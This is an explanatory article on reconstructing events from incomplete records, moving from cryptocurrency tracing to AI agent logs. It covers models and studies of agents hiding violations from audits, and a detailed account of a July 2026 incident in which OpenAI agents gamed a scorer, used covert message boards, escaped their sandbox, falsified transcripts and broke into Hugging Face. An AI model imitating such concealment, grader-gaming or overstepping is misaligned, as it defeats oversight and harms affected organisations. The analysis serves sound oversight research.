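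Reactor's other methods are also harder to check by hand. Besides shared spending, it uses information from outside the blockchain and behavioural patterns typical of particular services, according to Money Laundering Watch. The government gave the defence a general account of the behavioural heuristics but wanted to keep the details confidential, including how Chainalysis weighs each pattern and what behaviour would lead it to leave an address out of a cluster. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the government's reason was that people who knew these details could change their behaviour to avoid detection. That concern is fair, but keeping the details secret also limits what outside researchers can test. A company could reduce this conflict by letting independent researchers run its software on wallets with known owners and publish only the error rates.

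The rules of evidence encourage courts to ask for error rates. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* quotes an official note from 2023, which says that a judge should receive an estimate of the method's error rate "where possible". That wording allows evidence without an estimate, and the Sterlingov ruling shows that a court may admit it.

A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and the court sentenced him that November to 12 years and six months in prison, according to the IRS. On appeal, he argued that the government had not tied him to a crime in Washington, DC, where he was tried, and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The appeals court upheld the conviction on September 25, 2026. It found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog reliable enough, according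 to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

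## What happens to the inference when the subject tries to hide?

Accidental losses, such as those from full buffers and expiry timers, don't depend on what the entries contain. But a person or an AI agent with something to hide removes particular entries or acts through a side channel. The log may then look almost as complete as before while lacking the entries an investigator most needs.

### Why chosen gaps are worse than random ones

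Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unauthorised. In one case, a fault loses 5 percent of all log entries at random. In a second case, the same fault loses 5 percent of the ordinary entries, and the agent removes the entries for 90 of its unauthorised actions.

| | Random loss only | Random loss and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entries | 500 | 585 |
| Completeness of the log | 95% | 94% |
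| Unauthorised actions among the missing entries | 5 | 90 |
| Unauthorised share of the missing entries | 1% | 15% |
| Unauthorised share of the surviving entries | 1% | 0.1% |

If log entries are lost at random, an investigator can estimate the rate of unauthorised actions correctly from the entries that survive. If the agent instead deletes nine in ten of the entries that record its unauthorised actions, the same method gives about a tenth of the true rate. When such actions are rare, these deletions barely change the completeness of the log, so checking completeness won't reveal the problem. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that an entry is missing depends on what it would have contained.

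Suppose the investigator's method treats every missing action as ordinary. It is right about 99 percent of the gaps in the first case and 85 percent in the second, where it is wrong about all 90 actions the agent concealed. Researchers who tested this method by deleting entries at random, as in the goal recognition tests, would correctly report an accuracy of 99 percent, but that figure would not apply to an agent that deletes its own records.

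Deletion also makes each gap more suspicious. A missing entry has a 1 percent chance of concealing an unauthorised action in the first case and a 15 percent chance in the second. To use this difference, an investigator needs some idea of how selectively the agent deleted entries, and has to get it from somewhere other than the surviving log.

People can also change their behaviour once they know how a method works, as the government feared in the Sterlingov case. The method may then become less accurate, even though the original test was sound. The best evidence of this comes from cryptocurrency, because some users have been trying to avoid tracing for over a decade.

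### Which assumptions fail

Each of the main ways of hiding cryptocurrency payments undermines a different assumption that tracers make.

| Method | What people do | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint transaction | Several people build one payment together | Addresses that spend together have the same owner |
| Mixing service | People pay into a common pool and withdraw to new addresses | Following a coin's movements leads to its next owner |
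| Privacy coin | The currency's software conceals the payer, the recipient or the amount | The ledger shows who paid whom, and how much |
| Move between ledgers | People exchange one currency for another | The money stays on the ledger that the tracer is reading |

Joint transactions have "somewhat eroded" the accuracy of the shared-spending rule, according to *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (Yousaf, Kappos and Meiklejohn, 2018). Tracers have since developed ways to avoid the resulting errors, and the rule remains standard in Bitcoin tracing tools.

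If the tracer doesn't notice that a transaction is joint, the result is a false merge. Noticing it prevents that error, but the tracer may still not know which participant received which coins. The amounts sometimes show this. If one person contributes 7 coins and another 4, and the outputs are 5, 2 and 4, only one division of the outputs matches the contributions (ignoring fees). Yousaf and colleagues report that researchers have used amounts in this way to link senders with recipients in Dash, a currency with built-in joint transactions.

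Mixing services can cause a larger loss. Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum ledger, accepts deposits of fixed sizes. Users withdraw to a new address by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The possible deposits behind a withdrawal make up its anonymity set, and a larger set gives better protection. Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues (2023), in *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, looked for revealing habits, such as using one address for both the deposit and the withdrawal. Using these habits to rule out deposits shrank the anonymity set by 27 percent on average. A withdrawal that could have come from any of 1,000 deposits would still have about 730 possible sources, far too many to identify a person.

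### Monero's decoys

When someone spends a coin in Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, the ledger lists it alongside decoys, which are coins the payer is not spending. A cryptographic signature proves that the payer owns one of the listed coins without revealing which. In principle, a tracer faced with one real coin and four decoys has a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly.

Möser, Soska and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017) that tracers could do much better. Monero's early software let people omit decoys, and 64 percent of all inputs (coins spent in a payment) up to April 2017 had none. These inputs exposed other people's payments too. Suppose one payment lists only coin A, and another lists coins A and B. The first payment must have spent A, so the second must have spent B. The tracer can then rule out B wherever else it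 appears as a decoy, which may reveal which coins other payments spent.

A program that repeated this elimination identified the real coin with certainty in 63 percent of the 6.3 million inputs that had decoys. The share fell as Monero's software changed.

| Period | Inputs with decoys | Real coin identified with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Before a minimum of two decoys took effect in March 2016 | 2.05 million | 77% |
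| From then until a software update in December 2016 | 3.16 million | 62% |
| From the update until April 2017 | 1.05 million | 40% |

Adding more decoys improved protection, but the program still identified 18 to 28 percent of inputs with ten or more decoys, depending on the period.

Möser and colleagues also found a way to guess the real coin when elimination failed. People usually spend coins soon after receiving them, but Monero's software often chose much older coins as decoys. The newest coin on the list was therefore usually the real one. This guess was right for 92 percent of the inputs that elimination had already solved.

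That figure was too high for inputs in general. Elimination works best when the decoys are old, which is also when the newest coin stands out. Möser and colleagues therefore simulated payments to estimate accuracy for the unsolved inputs, and arrived at a lower bound of about 60 percent. Solved inputs where the guess was right made up 58.1 percent of the total, and unsolved inputs made up 37.1 percent, so the estimate for all inputs with decoys was

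$$58.1\% + 0.60 \times 37.1\% \approx 80\%.$$

They also made payments between their own wallets, so they knew the right answer. The guess was right 95 percent of the time when they waited an average of 30 minutes between payments, 90 percent when they waited four hours, and 42 percent when they waited a day. The last figure comes from only 12 payments, but it shows how much an average across users can mislead about someone whose habits differ from most.

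Monero's developers then fixed much of what the tracers had exploited. They changed how decoys were selected in December 2016, and Möser and colleagues estimated that guessing the newest coin would then succeed 45 percent of the time for payments with four decoys. A transaction format introduced in January 2017 was generally immune to elimination, and a release that September made further changes based on their recommendations. Applying the 80 percent figure to later payments would therefore have greatly overstated how often the guess was right.

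### Zcash's shielded pool

Zcash conceals more than Monero did at the time, but only for people who use its main privacy feature, the shielded pool. The pool hides the addresses and amounts of payments made inside it, but deposits and withdrawals are visible.

*An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2018) covers the ledger up to January 2018. Of 2.2 million transactions, 15 percent involved the pool, and only 0.3 percent took place entirely within it. Transactions outside the pool looked much like Bitcoin payments. All newly created coins had to pass through the pool, so much of its traffic came from the currency's founders, who received a share of new coins, and miners, who earned new coins by maintaining the ledger.

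Almost three-quarters of the founders' deposits were exactly 249.9999 coins. Kappos and colleagues found 1,953 withdrawals of exactly 250.0001 coins, with similar timing to the deposits, and attributed all of them to the founders. The researchers identified miners' withdrawals from the way a mining group often paid more than 100 addresses at once, including one already known to belong to the group.

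These two rules accounted for 65.6 percent of the value withdrawn from the pool. Matching deposits and withdrawals of the same unusual amount raised the total to 69.1 percent. Kappos and colleagues had no independent record to check the founder and miner rules against, although the close match in amounts and timing makes the founder rule plausible.

The total is weak evidence of how well the methods work against someone who is trying to hide, because most of the linked value belonged to founders and miners, who had to use the pool and followed predictable routines. Kappos and colleagues could infer relatively little about the payments inside the pool. Linking the founders and miners still weakened everyone else's privacy, because if a tracer can rule out 69 of every 100 coins as the source of a withdrawal, only 31 possible sources remain.

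The founders also changed their behaviour after Kappos and colleagues reported the results to Zcash's creators, so a rule that had identified thousands of withdrawals was unreliable for later ones.

### Following money to another ledger

A person who exchanges bitcoins for another currency breaks the trail on Bitcoin's ledger. The new coins appear on a different ledger, at a different address and in a different amount. Yousaf and colleagues note that the criminals behind the WannaCry ransomware used the trading platform ShapeShift to convert bitcoins into Monero.

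ShapeShift did not require accounts until October 2018, but it published a list of recent trades. Yousaf and colleagues downloaded the list every five seconds for nearly 13 months and collected 2.8 million trades. For each one, they searched the ledger of the currency being sold for a deposit of the same amount at about the same time. If exactly one deposit matched, they looked up its receiving address in ShapeShift's public records, which showed whether the platform owned the address and which payment it had made on the other ledger.

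For the eight most popular currencies, this method found both ends of a trade 82 percent of the time on average. Moving money between ledgers therefore hid much less than users might have expected, but only because ShapeShift published a list of its trades. Changelly, a rival platform, published no such list. ShapeShift's list was also incomplete, since several of the researchers' own early test trades never appeared in it.

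Investigators can lose track of an AI agent when it moves to an outside service that keeps no records or won't share them.

The traceable share of stolen money can change when thieves use several of these methods, as it did after the February 2025 theft of about $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, posted successive estimates of what had happened to the money.

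| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| March 20 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| April 21 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The untraceable share fell by more than half in 16 days, then more than tripled over the following month. In April, Zhou estimated that about $386 million could no longer be traced and wrote that most of it had passed through mixing services. These are the company's own figures, and a single estimate from March would have been a poor guide to the eventual loss. The last column also shows that money is much easier to trace than to recover.

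### What hiding can give away

The same studies show why attempts to hide often fail. Privacy tools have to be used consistently, and many people use them carelessly. A single mistake in any payment can be enough for a tracer to make a link. This advantage is smaller when the tracer has to follow a particular person, who may not make a mistake.

Other people's choices can expose a careful user too. Möser and colleagues collected 73,667 payouts that Monero mining groups had published on their websites. Each published payout could help a tracer rule out decoys in unrelated payments. A payment could even lose its protection later, if the owner of a coin it had used as a decoy spent that coin openly.

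Attempts to hide can themselves leave evidence. Tracers can see that money entered a mixing service, even if they can't tell where it went next. An AI agent that deletes part of a numbered log leaves a gap in the numbering. Such signs help investigators decide where to look, but they are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Möser and colleagues estimated that illicit use accounted for at most 25 percent of transactions in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, which suggests that most use was lawful.

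Investigators can also re-examine a permanent record as methods improve, so someone who hides a payment has to defeat both today's methods and any invented later. Möser and colleagues estimated that their methods exposed more than 200,000 Monero transactions made between July 2016 and February 2017. The software updates that protected later payments could not protect those already on the ledger.

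Investigators of AI agents have this advantage only if someone keeps the logs, and OpenClaw's runtime logs can disappear after a day. Even a permanent log may have no record of a message sent through a side channel.

### Why more auditing can produce better concealment

Tracing influences what people do next, and audits could influence AI agents in the same way. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) study this possibility in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, using a mathematical model with two players, an AI agent and the provider that trains it.

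The provider first sets the agent's training objective, including the penalty for a detected violation, and commits to a random procedure for choosing how to evaluate the agent's work. The agent knows the odds and then chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting a command history or using a part of the system with weaker logging. Concealment has a drawback for the agent but makes an audit less likely to find evidence. The model covers agents of different types, so a policy that deters one may fail to deter another.

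A simplified example shows the main result. Suppose the penalty for a detected violation is 10 points. An audit finds evidence of an open violation 90 percent of the time. If the agent gives up 2 points to hide the violation, that chance falls to 30 percent. One agent would gain 3 points from a violation and another would gain 6.

| | Audits of 20% of runs | Audits of 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 1.8 | 4.5 |
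| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Agent that would gain 3 | Violates openly | Complies |
| Agent that would gain 6 | Violates openly | Violates and hides it |
| Chance of catching each violation | 18% | 15% |

More auditing stops one agent from violating the rules. The other still gains from a violation, but the higher risk of an audit now makes concealment worth the effort. The provider audits two and a half times as often but is less likely to catch each violation. If it assumed it still caught at least 18 percent of violations, it would underestimate how many it was missing. The extra auditing is still worthwhile in this example because it halves the number of violations.

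Auditing also changes the evidence available for reconstruction. An investigator who examined a violation would find evidence of it 90 percent of the time at the lower audit rate but 30 percent of the time at the higher one, so an accuracy measured at the lower rate would be far too high after the increase. Gans and Holden also show that the harm to outsiders from an agent that keeps committing violations can rise as auditing increases.

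The provider can try a larger penalty instead. Let $p$ be the probability of an audit, $S$ the penalty and $g$ the agent's gain. For each level of concealment $c$, let $k(c)$ be its cost and $q(c)$ the probability that an audit finds evidence. In this example, the provider deters the agent if

$$p \geq \frac{1}{S} \times \max_c \frac{g - k(c)}{q(c)}.$$

For the agent that would gain 6, the fraction is $6/0.9 \approx 6.7$ without concealment and $(6-2)/0.3 \approx 13.3$ with it. A penalty of 10 is therefore too small even if the provider audits every run. With a penalty of 267, auditing 5 percent of runs is enough.

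But if the agent can give up 2 points to erase all the evidence, $q(c)$ is zero and the agent keeps a net gain of 4, however often the provider audits and however large the penalty. The provider then needs to get better evidence, reduce the gain from violations, or make concealment harder.

Large penalties also fail if the agent can find out in advance whether an audit is coming. Suppose the agent would gain 6 points from a violation and must give up 1 point to find out. It can then violate only when there will be no audit, for an expected gain of $(1-p) \times 6 - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of an audit. The provider has to audit at least 83 percent of runs to remove that gain, and raising the penalty doesn't lower that figure. Rare audits with severe penalties therefore deter every type of agent only if evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out whether an audit is coming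 before it acts, and the provider can make the penalty large enough.

When a task has no authorised solution, an agent may get nothing for stopping and risk only credit that it could not earn honestly. Trying to cheat is then never worse for the agent than stopping, as long as the attempt has no other downside. Giving credit for stopping changes this. Gans and Holden argue that the July 2026 incident resembled this situation. In their analysis, evidence of the main violation survived, but the penalty was too small and the agents had reason to investigate a grader that was fixed in advance.

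Nobody has tested the model's predictions on deployed agents. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) likewise describes the result as a theoretical prediction rather than a measured failure rate. The model also assumes that the agent weighs costs and probabilities accurately, but a real agent may not. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into an agent's objective need not change which actions it prefers. They also note that concealment may cost an agent nothing if it uses the provider's own resources. In the example above, hiding would then be the better choice at any audit rate.

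*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a related result by treating training as selection. If developers penalise only the cheating that a monitor detects, training can favour systems that hide their cheating. In this model, a penalty can restore honest work on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with hidden cheating if concealment reduces the system's payoff by less than the penalty would and hidden cheating still has a higher payoff than honest work. Withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task is unsolvable, does not always select for concealment.

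### What agents did when told that someone was watching

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a laboratory test of a choice close to the one in Gans and Holden's model. Each coding task included a test that no correct solution could pass, so any agent that passed had cheated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. Ghosh then added one sentence to its instructions and ran the same tasks again.

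| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will check the transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 of 60 |

Ghosh then tested whether the agent would hide its remaining cheating. The instructions said that the session was recorded but that a second command tool was not. In fact, that tool was recorded too. The agent cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had no second tool and 24 in a new run without any notice of recording. It did not use the second tool to write any of the four cheating solutions.

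The notices deterred cheating, as the model predicts, but the test found no shift towards concealment. The test could probably have detected a shift large enough to restore all the original cheating, but it had only a 41 percent chance of detecting a shift half that size. Four cases are also too few to rule out occasional use of the private tool. The agent faced no stated penalty, and the most effective sentence gave a rule without mentioning any observer, so fear of detection may not explain the results.

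*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a similar pattern across several models on 20 small coding tasks. In the study's registered comparison, a stated rule deterred all the models, but a threat of review deterred only one. A third of the cheating agents considered in their reasoning whether they would be caught. They had no way to tamper with the logs, so the study could not show whether they would have tried.

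Ghosh did give Sonnet that opportunity in a separate test of 40 runs, by storing an editable transcript on the machine where it worked. Sonnet never edited the transcript, but no command in any run named the transcript's folder, so the result shows that Sonnet did not look for the opportunity, rather than that it found one and held back. With 40 runs, the true rate of tampering could be as high as about 9 percent.

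*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. The misconduct in the study included agents falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work. At a rate of 2 percent, a reconstruction method could score well on a random sample of sessions while failing on nearly all the evasive ones.

Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealment, because recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning text and logs. But Rein's examples and Zhang's 2 percent both come from cases where enough evidence survived for someone to notice, so neither would include an agent that had hidden its actions completely.

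## How much of the July 2026 incident could investigators with inside access reconstruct?

In the July 2026 incident, some of OpenAI's agents worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, but together the agents left far more evidence than anyone could read. Two groups with access to OpenAI's internal records reconstructed what the agents did. One was OpenAI. The other was Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both groups published their findings on August 26, 2026.

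### The course of the incident

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they could all fetch software from the same package repository. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages in the repository, reached the internet through it, and eventually broke into Hugging Face.

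| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note in the repository asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents gain forbidden internet access; a team at OpenAI notices this and the messages |
| June 26 | Agents obtain administrator rights over the repository |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
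| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity takes the repository offline; OpenAI rebuilds it, which clears the board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents start new message boards and regain internet access |
| July 10–13 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials, break into its systems, and take source code and some private data |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
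| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face, and then tells the public |

People at OpenAI saw the message board at least twice before the break-in. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. The company accepts that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

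The July 19 alert concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, which agents had continued to attack, and was not about Hugging Face either. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's repository server and the same outside storage account. Neither company had made the connection from its own records, but the match between the two sets of records was strong evidence of it.

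### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They interviewed OpenAI's researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not query the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The other 5 percent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

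The investigators' two main sources were about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The part of the repository that agents had used as a board held about 20 million entries. Agents consistently began their messages with "zz", so the investigators concentrated on the 1.2 million entries that started that way. From these they pieced together about 6,000 files, which agents had split up to share, and found about 63,000 other messages. With an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the remaining 18.8 million entries and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication.

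A message on the board was often unintelligible by itself, but the transcript of the agent that wrote it usually contained the agent's reasoning at the time. Transcripts of agents that read the message could show how they responded. Wijk and colleagues estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board. They had an AI model search every transcript for signs of the attack on Hugging Face, and the results indicated that about 700 of these agents had taken part.

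### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like this can miss agents that contributed in ways not yet known.

The investigators tested the set by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. With only 15 messages, both results are imprecise. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated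 that the set contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity, even though the search that produced it was designed to find the attack.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the main board's location followed by "zz".

| | First set | Later set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | 1,196, some of them also in the first set |
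| What OpenAI searched for | Signs of known steps in the break-in | Any use of the main message board |
| Agents the search could miss | Those that helped in ways nobody had thought to search for | Those that never used the main board |
| Sampled messages traced to an agent | 25% of those about the attack | 99% of those on any subject |

With the larger set, the investigators corrected a basic mistake about who had done what. The word "PHASEONE", which appeared often in messages and in agents' reasoning, was part of an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. The investigators had taken it for a stage of a large project. Once they could trace nearly every message to its author, they also concluded that each name on the board usually belonged to one consistent agent, which they had previously doubted.

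After their second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the records available on the third, they could follow several large projects from one agent to the next. They also discovered that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

The investigators did not repeat all their earlier work with the new data. For example, their conclusion that agents often knew they were doing something nobody had intended came from a check of 10 to 30 transcripts from the first set. The quotations support the claim that many agents knew this, but they can't establish how common this knowledge was among all 1,200, because the sample was small and the set was selected for signs of the attack.

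### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts did not record when individual actions took place, so the investigators looked for places where an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They used these as fixed points and assumed that the entries between them were evenly spaced. If entries $k_1$ and $k_2$ have known times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the estimated time of an entry $k$ between them is

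$$t = t_1 + \frac{k - k_1}{k_2 - k_1}\,(t_2 - t_1).$$

Suppose entry 200 happened at 10:00 and entry 260 at 10:30. The estimate for entry 220 is 10:10. But if the command in entry 210 took 25 minutes and the other steps split the remaining time equally, entry 220 actually happened at about 10:27.

The investigators measured such errors by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so each hidden one usually had another close by.

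A second check used exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Ten of these were fixed points, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between fixed points, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes. This is a fairer test of the method but a very small one. With no large errors among ten estimates, the true rate of large errors could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The ten estimates also don't test the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where the investigators expected some errors of hours.

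These time estimates are good enough to show how the attack developed over several days. They are less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first when the actions were only minutes apart. In one case, an agent appeared to have tampered with its transcript before the main message board existed. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, that their time estimate was far off, or that the event was not tampering.

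### Testing how complete the records were

The investigators repeated their tracing test on the final set of transcripts. They took another 100 random messages posted between July 7 and 13, leaving out shared files, and had an AI model search for the action that wrote each one.

| Result | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
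| Found neither | 1 |

In the six cases where the action was missing, the usual reason was that the agent's transcript ended before the message appeared or that a container reset had erased the relevant part. (The appendix lists seven reasons for these six messages, so it may count one message twice.)

In the test, the investigators could attribute 99 of the 100 messages to an agent in their set, so they concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. They found the action that produced the message in 93 cases, so they concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

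A sample of 100 leaves some doubt about both figures. The lowest plausible value for the first is the share $L$ at which a result of 99 or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

$$L^{100} + 100\,L^{99}(1 - L) = 0.025.$$

This gives $L \approx 0.946$. A similar calculation gives the upper limit, and the same method works for the second estimate.

| | Result in the sample | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
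|---|---|---|
| Messages whose author is in the transcript set | 99% | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| Messages whose action is in the transcripts | 93% | 86% to 97% |

The sample alone therefore doesn't quite justify "well over 95%", although a true share just below 95 percent would be barely plausible. "A bit over 90%" is a fair summary of the second result, but the range is wide. The board had about 63,000 messages apart from files. If 7 percent of the actions that wrote them are missing, that is about 4,400 actions, with a range of about 1,800 to 8,800.

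Errors in the tracing could change these figures too. In the earlier test, OpenAI's search found twice as many authors as the investigators' AI model had, so the model may have missed some actions recorded in the transcripts. It may also have credited some messages to the wrong agent, which would make the transcripts look more complete than they were.

The investigators separately estimated, from the timing and length of resets, that agents lost 3 to 4 percent of their activity after finding the board. This partly supports the tracing test, in which resets and shortened transcripts together explain most of the missing actions. However, their first estimate was 7.5 percent, and OpenAI redacted their reasons for lowering it, so outsiders can't check the adjustment.

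The test also can't measure how complete the whole record is, because it starts from messages on the main board and can't detect a missing action that produced no message there. Capture-recapture would not fill this gap, because it can't estimate how many actions there were of a type that one of the two sources never records. The test also gives more weight to agents that posted more. An agent that posted only five of the 63,000 messages had less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in the sample, even if it did something important elsewhere.

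### What the records still lacked

Agents shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, and they also exchanged messages in parts of the repository outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the repository's unauthorised communication. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. For communication elsewhere, they had only what agents mentioned in their transcripts. These mentions suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages, but the estimate is least reliable for agents that used only those channels, because the search for transcripts would have missed them.

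An unknown number of transcripts also end too early. This is partly why the investigators could not say which methods the agents had used to try to cheat when they submitted their answers.

Another reason was that many agents never reached that point. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. This was one of the largest single events in the period. The investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they could not determine what it was from 1,300 transcripts. A transcript records what an agent did and received, so it may not show a decision or fault elsewhere that shut the agent down.

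The message board may also have changed before OpenAI copied it on July 20. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no successful attempt, and they judged significant changes by agents unlikely. But agents obtained administrator credentials for the repository on July 13 and gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems on July 19. The investigators had no transcripts from the later period and could not check whether any agent used that access to change the board.

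The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the repository, and their data did not include the old message board. OpenAI had kept the old repository's storage, and OpenAI's report lists events there from as early as April 20. The investigators had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing between June 26 and July 6.

The known spoofed entries, in about 7 percent of the transcripts, were all small tests, but subtler ones could have gone undetected.

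### Mistakes by the AI analysts

No team could have read this much text in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified behaviour and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could. They found serious errors, some of which had gone unnoticed for a while:

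- An analyst left out a large amount of data when making an early chart.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- The search for falsified transcripts found 96 but missed several others that the investigators later came across.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, a copy of the same model, was asked to review the case and made the account worse. It suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

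This kind of slant is harder to correct than a count that is wrong in a known direction, because it affects which events the investigators hear about. The investigators worried that their examples might make the agents' reasoning seem too innocent or their cooperation too impressive. They also could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. They saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

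Some problems arose because the investigators could consult the data only at OpenAI's offices. They added several examples after leaving. In one, an agent seemed ready to sacrifice its own run for an experiment, but the analyst's notes did not make clear whether it had done so, and by then nobody on the team could check.

Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI. The findings they could test against the data, such as message tracing and time estimates, deserve more trust than general impressions of why agents acted as they did.

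### Where the two accounts differ

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so comparing it with their own account gives a rough check on both. The two accounts are only partly independent, because OpenAI's analysis drew on the investigators' work and the investigators took some technical details from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Event (times in UTC) | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
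|---|---|---|
| First messages after the repository was rebuilt, July 8 | 16:01 | By 17:00 on a smaller board; about 23:00 on the main one |
| An agent shares Hugging Face credentials, July 10 | 09:41; 14 credentials | About 09:40; two credentials |
| Agents first extract data from a Hugging Face server, July 11 | 04:38 | About 04:40 |
| Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face server, July 11 | 16:07 | About 16:00 |

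The two reports agree to within minutes on the times of the main steps in the attack, but they give different numbers of credentials, and neither explains why. The seven-hour difference over when the main message board started may be a matter of interpretation. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries in the repository, and had made several as tests. OpenAI may have counted one of these tests as the first message. If so, both groups dated the entries correctly but disagreed about what the agent was doing.

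They also emphasise different motives for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the correct flag but believed the scorer would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how a flag was obtained, so these agents could have passed by submitting the one they had.

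The investigators' evidence on motive comes from an AI's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The AI found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. It judged the scorer the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30 percent. The investigators did not check the AI's labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The analysis is therefore good evidence that both motives were common, but weak evidence about which mattered more.

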